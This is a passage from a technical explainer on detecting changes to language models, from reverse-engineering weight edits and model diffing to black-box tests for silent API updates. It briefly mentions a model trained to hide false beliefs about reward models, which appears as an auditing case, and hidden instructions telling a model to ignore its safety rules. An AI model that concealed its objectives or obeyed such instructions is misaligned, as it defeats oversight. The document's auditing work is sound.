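These signs can be misleading. The standard formula for weakening one direction in a model's hidden states (described earlier with Astra's repair of a looping model) also produces a rank-one difference, but it adds no fact. Ranks can also add up over successive updates, so merging twenty rank-16 adapters one after another, as in O'Neill's experiments, can leave a difference of rank 320.

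A large adapter can look like full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, introduces "intruder dimensions", which are prominent directions in the changed matrix that resemble none in the original. But a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with a rank-2,048 LoRA adapter had no intruder dimensions.

### Reading the edited fact from the difference

The difference left by an edit can also reveal which fact someone changed. With ROME, every row of $D$ is a multiple of $(C^{-1}k)^\top$, so multiplying $D$ by $C$ recovers the direction of $k$, the key for the edited subject. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this to MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They were concerned about privacy, because if a developer edits out someone's phone number and both versions of the model are public, comparing them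 can reveal whose number it was.

Their method begins with the rank of $D$, which normally gives the number of facts edited in one batch. It then decomposes $DC$ and collects the main row directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. For each name on a list of candidates, it computes the key $q$ that the original model produces and measures how much of that key lies in those directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|V^\top q\|}{\|q\|}$$

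In the small example, a candidate with the key $(1, 0, 1)$ scores 1, a candidate with $(1, 1, 1)$ scores 0.82, and a candidate with $(0, 1, 0)$ scores 0. Scoring candidates this way identified more than 99% of the edited subjects on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Once the method has picked out "United Kingdom", it still has to determine whether the edit concerned the prime minister, the capital or something else. Sun and colleagues use the fact that editing usually makes a model much more certain of the answer. They measure uncertainty by the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ and score each candidate question by

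$$\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

The invented probabilities used earlier (90% for "Keir", 8% for "Rishi" and 2% for "Andy") give an entropy of 0.375 before the edit. If the edited model gives "Andy" 99% and one other name 1%, the entropy falls to 0.056 and the score is 5.7. A question about the capital scores zero because its probabilities stay the same. An edit that replaced one near-certain answer with another would also score zero, but an observer with both models can detect it by comparing the answers.

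The attacker needs lists that include the right subject and question, and must know which editing algorithm the developer used. The method also has trouble with many edits, because a matrix with 4,096 rows can't have a rank above 4,096, however many facts someone writes into it. Sun's team also describes a defense in which the editor adds decoys to hide the real subjects.

### Checking a fact without the original

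People often upload altered models without the original, or without saying which model they started from. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, asked whether someone with only the altered model could tell that a particular fact had been edited. They edited about 1,000 facts in each of two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using ROME, MEMIT and two hypernetwork editors, MEND and MALMEN. They kept only the successful edits.

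For each fact, the researchers recorded the model's final hidden state and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next tokens. They then used just 126 examples, half of them edited facts, to train AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules and concentrates on the cases earlier rules got wrong. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edits with the share of edits that were flagged. ROME edits were the easiest to find, with F1 scores of 90.7 to 98.0. On unedited models, the classifier scored between 46 and 50, about the same as guessing.

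Edits were detectable mainly because the editing methods, ROME in particular, made the new answers unusually probable. For some methods, the probabilities alone revealed edits better than probabilities and hidden states together. With MEND on GPT-2 XL, for example, dropping the hidden states raised F1 from 53.6 to 73.0 on one dataset.

The classifier didn't need examples from the suspect model. When the researchers trained it on edits to GPT-2 XL and tested it on edits to a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, it still scored 95 for ROME, compared with 96.6 on the original. It did worse when the set of facts changed too, and its score for MALMEN fell as low as 6.8. The researchers assumed that the investigator knows which editing method to look for.

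The high scores would be less informative in a search through all the facts a model has learned. The best ROME result implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts, assuming half the test facts were edited. If one fact in 10,000 were edited, the classifier would raise about 140 false alarms for that edit. Facts that the original model had learned very well might cause even more false alarms because, like edited facts, they have high probabilities.

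Li and colleagues tried to identify what kind of edit had been made to a model. Their classifiers had to distinguish factual updates from misinformation, offensive content, bias and harmful advice, and all of these from unedited answers. Across 92 tests on four models, the average F1 score was 0.745 out of 1, and even the best classifier was wrong 13.8% of the time. Factual updates were the easiest category to recognize and unedited answers the hardest, so the classifiers often mistook original knowledge for an edit.

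The classifiers may not have detected traces of editing at all. One that saw only the question and the answer, with no hidden states or probabilities, usually did nearly as well as the best ones. It could recognize offensive content from the text, and the factual updates came from a separate dataset with its own style. The classifiers also worked about equally well whether or not the edits had succeeded. Li's team takes this as a sign that failed edits leave traces, but we would expect the same result if the classifiers mostly recognized the questions.

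A more recent method looks for edits and deletions and needs no training. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 84.2% across five models, with the old answer among the method's top five guesses 74.5% of the time.

### Tracing an edit through the weights alone

All these tests start from a fact someone already suspects. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, from the same team as the AdaBoost study, instead tries to recover the new answer from the edited matrix, without using a question. The researchers made 600 practice edits and trained another part of the model to output each edit's new answer when that edit's matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the information had to come from the matrix.

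The table compares this method, called EditScope, with the AdaBoost classifier. The ranges cover different models and datasets, so only large gaps mean much.

| Editor | AdaBoost: was this fact edited? (F1) | EditScope: what is the new answer? (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7 to 98.0 | 91.2% to 99.4% |
| MEMIT | 74.2 to 88.7 | 66.2% to 91.2% |
| MALMEN | 62.0 to 76.0 | Not tested |
| MEND | 53.6 to 81.4 | 99.5% to 99.7% |
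| AlphaEdit | Not tested | 1.9% to 2.8% |

MEND's edits are hard to spot from the model's behavior but easy to read from its weights. EditScope fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. The researchers think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights.

If a model had been edited to name the new prime minister, EditScope would output something like "Andy Burnham" but not his office. A separate classifier predicts which relation was edited, such as "head of government" or "place of birth". With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

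The claim that EditScope needs no original weights also needs some qualification, because the practice edits were apparently made to the same original model as the test edits. An investigator who had that model could find the changes by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. Someone without it would have to practice on the suspect model or a close relative, which is a harder test than the main experiments.

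An investigator may first want to know which layer to examine, and unusually similar rows in a layer's weight matrix can help identify it. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point the same way, so adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix unusually similar. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, the average similarity rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, the update's rows split about evenly between two opposite directions, and similarity didn't rise noticeably.

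Another check removes the largest rank-one pieces of a matrix, one at a time, and counts how many different continuations the model produces for the same text. GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36.

Removing the largest pieces of the matrix can also undo a ROME edit, because the edit is often among them. This requires no training, unlike the masks that Holmov and colleagues used to recover old facts. At best, it restored the original next token for 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. However, the researchers chose how many pieces to remove by comparing the results with the original answers, which an investigator wouldn't have.

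Undoing AlphaEdit's changes required removing far more pieces: the best setting for Llama 3 removed 2,162 and restored 64% of the answers. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the method restored between 47% and 67% of the answers, depending on the model. The method also removes edits indiscriminately, so it would undo a correct update about Burnham along with any false ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a way to reverse chosen edits while preserving the rest.

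### Comparing what two models compute

After ordinary fine-tuning, the changes in the weights are usually too complicated to trace to individual facts. An observer who has both versions of the model can instead run the same text through each and compare their activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes the text. Researchers call this model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a very simple comparison can reveal what a model was trained on. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models and took the average difference between their hidden states $h$ at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer:

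$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

Two techniques turned this difference, which is a list of numbers, into words. One inserts it into the model's computation and records which tokens become likely. The other adds it to the hidden states repeatedly while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the likely tokens from the first technique included "Culinary". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about a cake-baking method.

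The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had been trained on synthetic documents about false facts. They gave the activation results to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each fine-tuned model and its original, and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. GPT-5 identified the general purpose for 91% of the models and many of the details for 30%. Without the activation results, the figures fell to 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts.

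The signal seems to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by adding a constant bias toward cakes to its hidden states, even when it reads about something else. When the researchers replaced this constant part of the hidden states with its value in the original model, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting the cake documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

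More elaborate methods try to break the difference into separate features. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models' activations, with a separate direction $d$ for each feature in each model. For any feature, the ratio

$$R = \frac{\|d_{\text{original}}\|}{\|d_{\text{original}}\| + \|d_{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

is about 0.5 if both models use it equally and close to 0 if it is new. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small updates, because they learn to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, and a rare new feature contributes little to that.

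*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a second goal, reconstructing the difference between the two models. On ten fine-tuned models, this version found features that controlled the trained behavior, and it performed about as well as the activation averages. One of the models had been taught false claims about an abortion vote in Kansas, and the main feature responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "turnout".

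A feature that looks new may be a product of the method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test with known shared and exclusive features. In real crosscoders, exclusive features are, oddly, active far more often than shared ones. The same pattern appeared in this test when the crosscoder had 1,024 slots for 700 features, but disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge for model diffing.

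### Broad updates leave fainter traces

Minder's team found that the trace faded quickly when they added ordinary web text to the training data. With equal amounts of ordinary text and synthetic documents, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Slocum's team used the same mixture to teach facts, so one of the most effective ways to change a model's knowledge is also hard to detect with this method. Adding ordinary text also made some models learn the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the fading. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

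*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works better with mixed data. It compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens are listed most often. A model trained on news about Burnham might raise the score of "minister" slightly even in a recipe, where it would never write the word. The method gave better results than activation averages at every mixture tested, up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

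Kocher's team also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained this model to hold 52 false beliefs about the programs that score AI answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52. But "chocolate" only hinted at the belief that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and an auditor would still have to work out the rest. The results also depended on the choice of text, since a belief about answers in Spanish showed up only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text.

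For a model trained on two subjects, cake baking and comments in computer code, a further calculation sorted the tokens into groups, two of which roughly matched those subjects. A third consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. So even a clear signal may reflect the format of the new text instead of its content.

Interpreting all these tokens and features takes work, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in ordinary language. They created many artificial weight changes with known descriptions and trained the adapter to produce those descriptions. In one of their two tests, models accurately summarized knowledge that fine-tuning had added. They present the method as a proof of concept. For broad changes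 in behavior, comparing the models' answers may be enough. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), a language model that compared answers performed about as well as a method based on internal features.

The comparison can also work with a model older than the immediate predecessor. Minder's team got similar results when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the model that existed before any chat training. But if a developer trains a new version from scratch, its neurons have no natural counterparts in the old one. Subtracting the weights then gives large differences everywhere, so an observer learns more by asking both versions factual questions, such as who is prime minister.

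## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

An observer can ask an old and a new version of a model the same factual question only while both are available. When a company updates a model without changing its name, the old version usually disappears at once, so the observer needs to have saved its answers beforehand. They send a set of prompts to the model's endpoint, the network address where the provider serves it to paying users. Weeks later, they send the same prompts again and judge whether the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than chance would explain.

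### False alarms and misses

For a prompt $x$, let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint gave the answer $y$ on the first date, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that it gives that answer now. The test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

Because the observer sees only samples of answers, never $P$ or $Q$ themselves, they may report a change when $P$ and $Q$ are the same (a false alarm) or fail to report one when they differ (a miss). Testers usually fix the rate of false alarms in advance, often at 5%, and then try to maximize the test's power, which is the share of real changes it detects. A stricter limit on false alarms means more misses unless the observer collects more answers.

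As calculated earlier, an observer who counts answers to a single question needs about 1,100 answers on each date to notice that the probability of "Andy" has risen from 2% to 4%. The methods described here need far fewer, because they combine small shifts across many prompts, read the probabilities directly, or look for prompts on which a tiny change in the model has a large effect.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

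Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random at any temperature above zero. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation, but in practice some remains.

The rest comes from rounding. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which a processor adds numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but small differences can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Successive requests may also go to different types of hardware.

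In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and requested the log-probabilities of the next token. The values fluctuated around steady averages, so an observer who treated every difference between two replies as a change in the model would constantly raise false alarms.

### Comparing whole answers

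Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs nothing but text. The obvious approach, counting how often each exact answer appears, fails for long answers because hardly any answer appears twice. They instead measure how similar the answers are, using the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If $k(y, y')$ is that number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two dates is

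$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y'_P) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q, y'_Q) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P, y_Q)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two answers from the same date, and the third is twice the average similarity between answers from different dates. The MMD is positive if answers resemble others from their own date more than answers from the other date.

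Suppose an endpoint always answered "Keir Starmer" in June, but in September it gives that answer half the time and "Andy Burnham" the other half. Assume each name is two tokens. Two June answers match in both positions. Two September answers are the same half the time, so they match in one position on average. A June answer and a September answer also match in one position on average. The MMD is the June average plus the September average, minus twice the average between the two months, which gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. If nothing had changed, it would be 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

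With real samples the MMD is rarely exactly zero, so the observer needs to know how large it could get by chance. One way to find out is a permutation test, in which the observer pools the answers from both dates, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original one, the observer reports a change.

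Gao's team tried the method on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered by watermarking or quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, which took 42 training steps. This worked even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, so an observer may be able to detect an update without guessing its subject.

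*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that other tests compare psycholinguistic features of the text, such as the share of words that express emotion. A test like that would probably detect a change in writing style more readily than a change in factual knowledge, such as the name of a new prime minister.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

If a model's weights are public, an observer can generate as many reference answers as they like on their own machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make only one paid request per prompt. The method checks whether an endpoint behaves like the published model, so it can reveal a change even if nobody recorded the endpoint's earlier answers.

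For each prompt, the observer gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The local model then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. A token that the model considers most likely has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The endpoint's answer gets a position between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\text{local answers with a lower score} + U \times \text{local answers with the same score}}{100}$$

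$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores above 73 of the local ones, with no ties, has $r = 0.73$. If the endpoint runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so the values from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. To measure how far $n$ values depart from that, the observer sorts them from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

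$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - \frac{j - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_j$ is the $j$th value in the sorted list, and $(j - 0.5)/n$ is where it would lie if the values were evenly spaced.

Values of 0.25 and 0.75 are perfectly spread and give 0.04. Values of 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.50, which suggests that the endpoint's answers are stranger than the local model's. A real test uses about 100 prompts.

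Because each prompt appears only once and can come from ordinary conversations, a provider would have trouble recognizing the test and treating it specially. The score is also less sensitive to formatting than a comparison of characters. When Zhu's team tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the MMD test reported a difference every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After the team restored the space, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

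The method detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It mostly failed to detect models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits, as did the MMD test. Its main limitation is that it needs a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on Claude, Gemini or the GPT models sold by OpenAI.

### Tracking log-probabilities

With log-probabilities, a single output token reveals much more, because the observer also sees how close the alternatives came. Chauvin's team built Log Probability Tracking on this. The observer sends "x", asks for one token and saves the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. After about ten requests on each date, they average the values for each token and calculate

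$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two dates, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than the usual fluctuation.

In the prime minister example, suppose "Andy" rises from 2% to 4% while "Keir" falls from 90% to 88% and "Rishi" stays at 8%. The log-probabilities change by 0.69, 0.02 and 0, so $S$ is 0.24. If the endpoint's ordinary fluctuation were around 0.02, a few requests would be enough to detect the change.

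The team created a benchmark called TinyChange to compare how well methods detect small changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Across five models, Log Probability Tracking had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, and guessing would score 0.5. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and the MMD test scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap, so Log Probability Tracking's clearer advantage is its cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly log-probability request costs $0.14 a year, while asking the algebra questions every hour costs $332.

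Chauvin and colleagues report that the method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had more trouble with LoRA, because a LoRA step in this benchmark changed the weights far less. In one small Qwen model, the first LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. Teaching a model a fact would normally take much more than one step of training, so this weakness may matter little in practice.

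Limited access is the bigger problem. In 2025, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. That September, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive.

### Looking for ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token.

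If the top two tokens have scores that differ by $d$ and all others are far behind, the formula for turning scores into probabilities simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading token and $T$ is the temperature. Now suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. The effect depends on the temperature and on whether the tokens were tied:

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | Tokens 1 point apart before the update |
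|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | Practically 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | Practically 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, the tied prompt goes from producing two tokens equally often to producing one of them almost every time after the model changes, and a few answers are enough to show it. The other prompt becomes useless because it produces the same token before and after the change.

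The reason is that temperature affects both the signal and the noise. If an update shifts the gap by a small amount $\delta$, the probability moves by about $\delta\,p(1-p)/T$. The random variation in a single answer has variance $p(1-p)$. Squaring the movement and dividing by that variance gives the strength of the evidence per answer:

$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at ¼ while $T^2$ shrinks, so the evidence grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If there is no tie, the evidence falls to zero, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-d/T}$, much faster than $T^2$. The paper proves the same result for any number of tied tokens and for nearly every direction the weights could move.

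Exact ties are common, even though scores can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute them to limited numerical precision and the fluctuations described above.

To find border inputs, the observer sends very short prompts, often a single token, three times each at temperature zero. Any prompt that produces more than one first token is a border input. A prompt whose top two first tokens are evenly tied has a one-in-four chance of giving three identical answers and being missed, but sending each prompt a fourth time would save money only if more than 75% of prompts were border inputs. The observer then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three answers per input, or 15 tokens in total.

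On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT detected model changes with an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier text-only method, the MMD test run at temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.88 but cost $67 a year, hence the claimed 30-fold saving. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

| Method | What the observer needs | Smallest fine-tuning change detected | Cost |
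|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 42 steps, more than half the time | $67 a year for hourly checks at temperature zero |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy of the model | Part of one pass through 500 examples | 100 requests per test, plus 10,000 answers generated locally |
| Log Probability Tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 step | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
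| B3IT | Text and control of the temperature | 1 step, with an AUC of 0.87 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The detection figures come from different models and training settings, so they give only a rough ranking.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and including endpoints that answer only after some reasoning. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. This makes the inputs good detectors, but it also means that an observer has to search again after each change.

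This trial excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most capable models. An earlier search that included a few expensive endpoints found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests. This may be because Amazon's servers fluctuate less.

Log Probability Tracking and B3IT do not work in their standard forms on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not offer log-probabilities or a temperature setting for that model. An observer would instead have to compare longer answers at the temperature OpenAI chooses.

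### When ten identical answers mean nothing

Suppose a border input used to give two tokens equally often, and today it gives the same one ten times in a row. If nothing had changed, this would happen with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%$$

For a single input, that is good evidence of a change. But an observer who tracks 500 such inputs and reports every run like this should expect about one false alarm per round of testing, with a 62% chance of at least one.

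The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5% across 500 inputs, each input may raise a false alarm only 0.01% of the time, so the observer needs 15 identical answers instead of 10. Repeating the test daily for a year raises that number to 23. These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the server stores a reply and returns it again, identical answers are much more common and the correction is too weak.

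B3IT has the same problem on a larger scale. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to an input, three queries return the same answer a quarter of the time. Chauvin's team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, so roughly 1,500 of their 6,000 checks could have returned three identical answers by chance. They therefore averaged over inputs and counted a change only if the difference stayed small for at least four days and then large for at least four more.

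*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that accumulates evidence across repeated tests. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, converts the replies into lists of numbers and measures how far they are from an earlier baseline. It turns each comparison into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the standard approach, a monitor multiplies successive e-values. If each is valid given the earlier results, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a real change is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. With an alarm threshold of 20, five weak results with e-values of 2 each would trigger an alarm, because their product is 32. However, all of Stability Monitor's comparisons share a baseline, so an unusual baseline could push them all in the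 same direction.

In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different serving software on the next set of requests. It needed 18 sets to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Changes on live endpoints

Chauvin's team used Log Probability Tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers in the second half of 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 involved models with public weights. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, Chutes had 11 on 71, and xAI had one, on Grok 4. The team found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

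When the researchers asked about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The absence of alarms at OpenAI is weaker evidence of stability than the benchmark results might suggest. To avoid false alarms, the team reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the listed tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. One step of fine-tuning, or even a modest factual update, could easily produce a smaller shift.

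The B3IT trial monitored 53 endpoints in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. One had a public explanation. On 29 January, the provider Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes the switch as silent "though with a public announcement". Anyone whose software requested the old model would have started receiving answers from the new one, and might not have noticed without reading the changelog.

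This case confirms that B3IT caught a real change of weights. Two more of the eight alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced a redirect of the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so these two providers may have made a similar switch, but neither has confirmed it. The other five alarms have no known explanation.

Other audits compared endpoints with a reference model at one point in time. In summer 2024, Gao's team tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights, even after allowing for two common levels of numerical precision. The 11 included every Perplexity endpoint tested. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Zhu's team later found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B as served by Nebius and Novita.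 These audits can show that an endpoint differs from its reference, but not when it began to differ or whether it ever matched.

Some providers also serve the same model much more consistently than others. When Stability Monitor tracked one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025, the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm on nearly every check. DeepInfra seems unlikely to have replaced the weights every few hours, so something in its serving system probably kept varying.

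### What an alarm leaves open

These methods all rely on the model's output, so an alarm shows only that the output changed. The cause could be new weights, with or without new knowledge, or something else in the system that serves the model. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change on an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. On Chutes, Chauvin's team saw the returned tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, and attributed this to a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

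A strong signal doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have changed. In Zhu's experiments, hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect than any form of quantization, although only quantization changes the weights. Greater sensitivity doesn't solve this problem, and it makes alarms harder to interpret, because a monitor that responds to one step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation will react to updates that teach the model practically nothing.

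Some auditors want to ignore differences in how a model is served, because they are checking whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts the many legitimate ways of serving a model as the same model. It kept false alarms within its target on 26 endpoints serving the claimed model, and with a few hundred requests it could detect a substitution that affected 10% of requests. It requires some local scoring.

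In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the audit closest to a test of knowledge. They ask about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, where it gives the same answer each time but other models often give a different one. Wrong answers are useful too, as long as the model repeats them. The method detected all 155 substitutions of one commercial model for another of similar or lower price, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. It also flagged seven of 28 reseller endpoints, and six of those seven were advertised as serving Claude models.

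Fang's team then varied the hidden instructions, the temperature and the added documents. Their method raised no alarms in 30 tests where the model stayed the same, while the MMD test raised 29. Those 29 alarms are false if the observer wants to know whether the model changed, but correct if the observer is only interested in its output.

This robustness also makes updates harder to detect. The audit passed one endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that disagreed with the reference on 5.4% of questions, compared with 1.3% when the reference was tested against itself. Training a model on July's news might change almost none of its answers to old, obscure questions, so the model could learn that Andy Burnham is prime minister and still pass.

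## Measuring how recent a model's knowledge is

To find out whether an update gave a model newer knowledge, a tester can ask about events in date order and see where the right answers stop. That date is the model's effective cutoff for the subject tested. The test needs only the model's text replies, so it works on commercial models as long as the tester can turn off search.

### From dated questions to a date

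For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from them, and the team kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers were unpredictable before the news broke. They told each model they tested to answer briefly, without speculating, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by how well it matched the reference answer.

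An algorithm called PELT looks for dates at which the average score shifts. It divides the scores into segments and, in a common version, minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \;+\; \beta \times \text{number of breaks}$$

Here $s_i$ is a score, $\bar{s}$ is the average of its segment, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each break. Suppose six monthly scores are 1.8, 1.6, 1.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Without a break, the squared distances from the overall average add up to 3.88. A break after the third month reduces that sum to 0.04. If $\beta$ is 1, the total with one break is 1.04, which is less than 3.88, so the algorithm reports the break. A second break could reduce the sum by at most 0.04, which is less than the penalty, so the algorithm doesn't add one.

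Real scores often fall less neatly. These are monthly averages for three models from late 2025, taken from the online results that Pęzik and colleagues publish:

| Month of the events | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| July 2024 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 1.49 |
| September 2024 | 1.83 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
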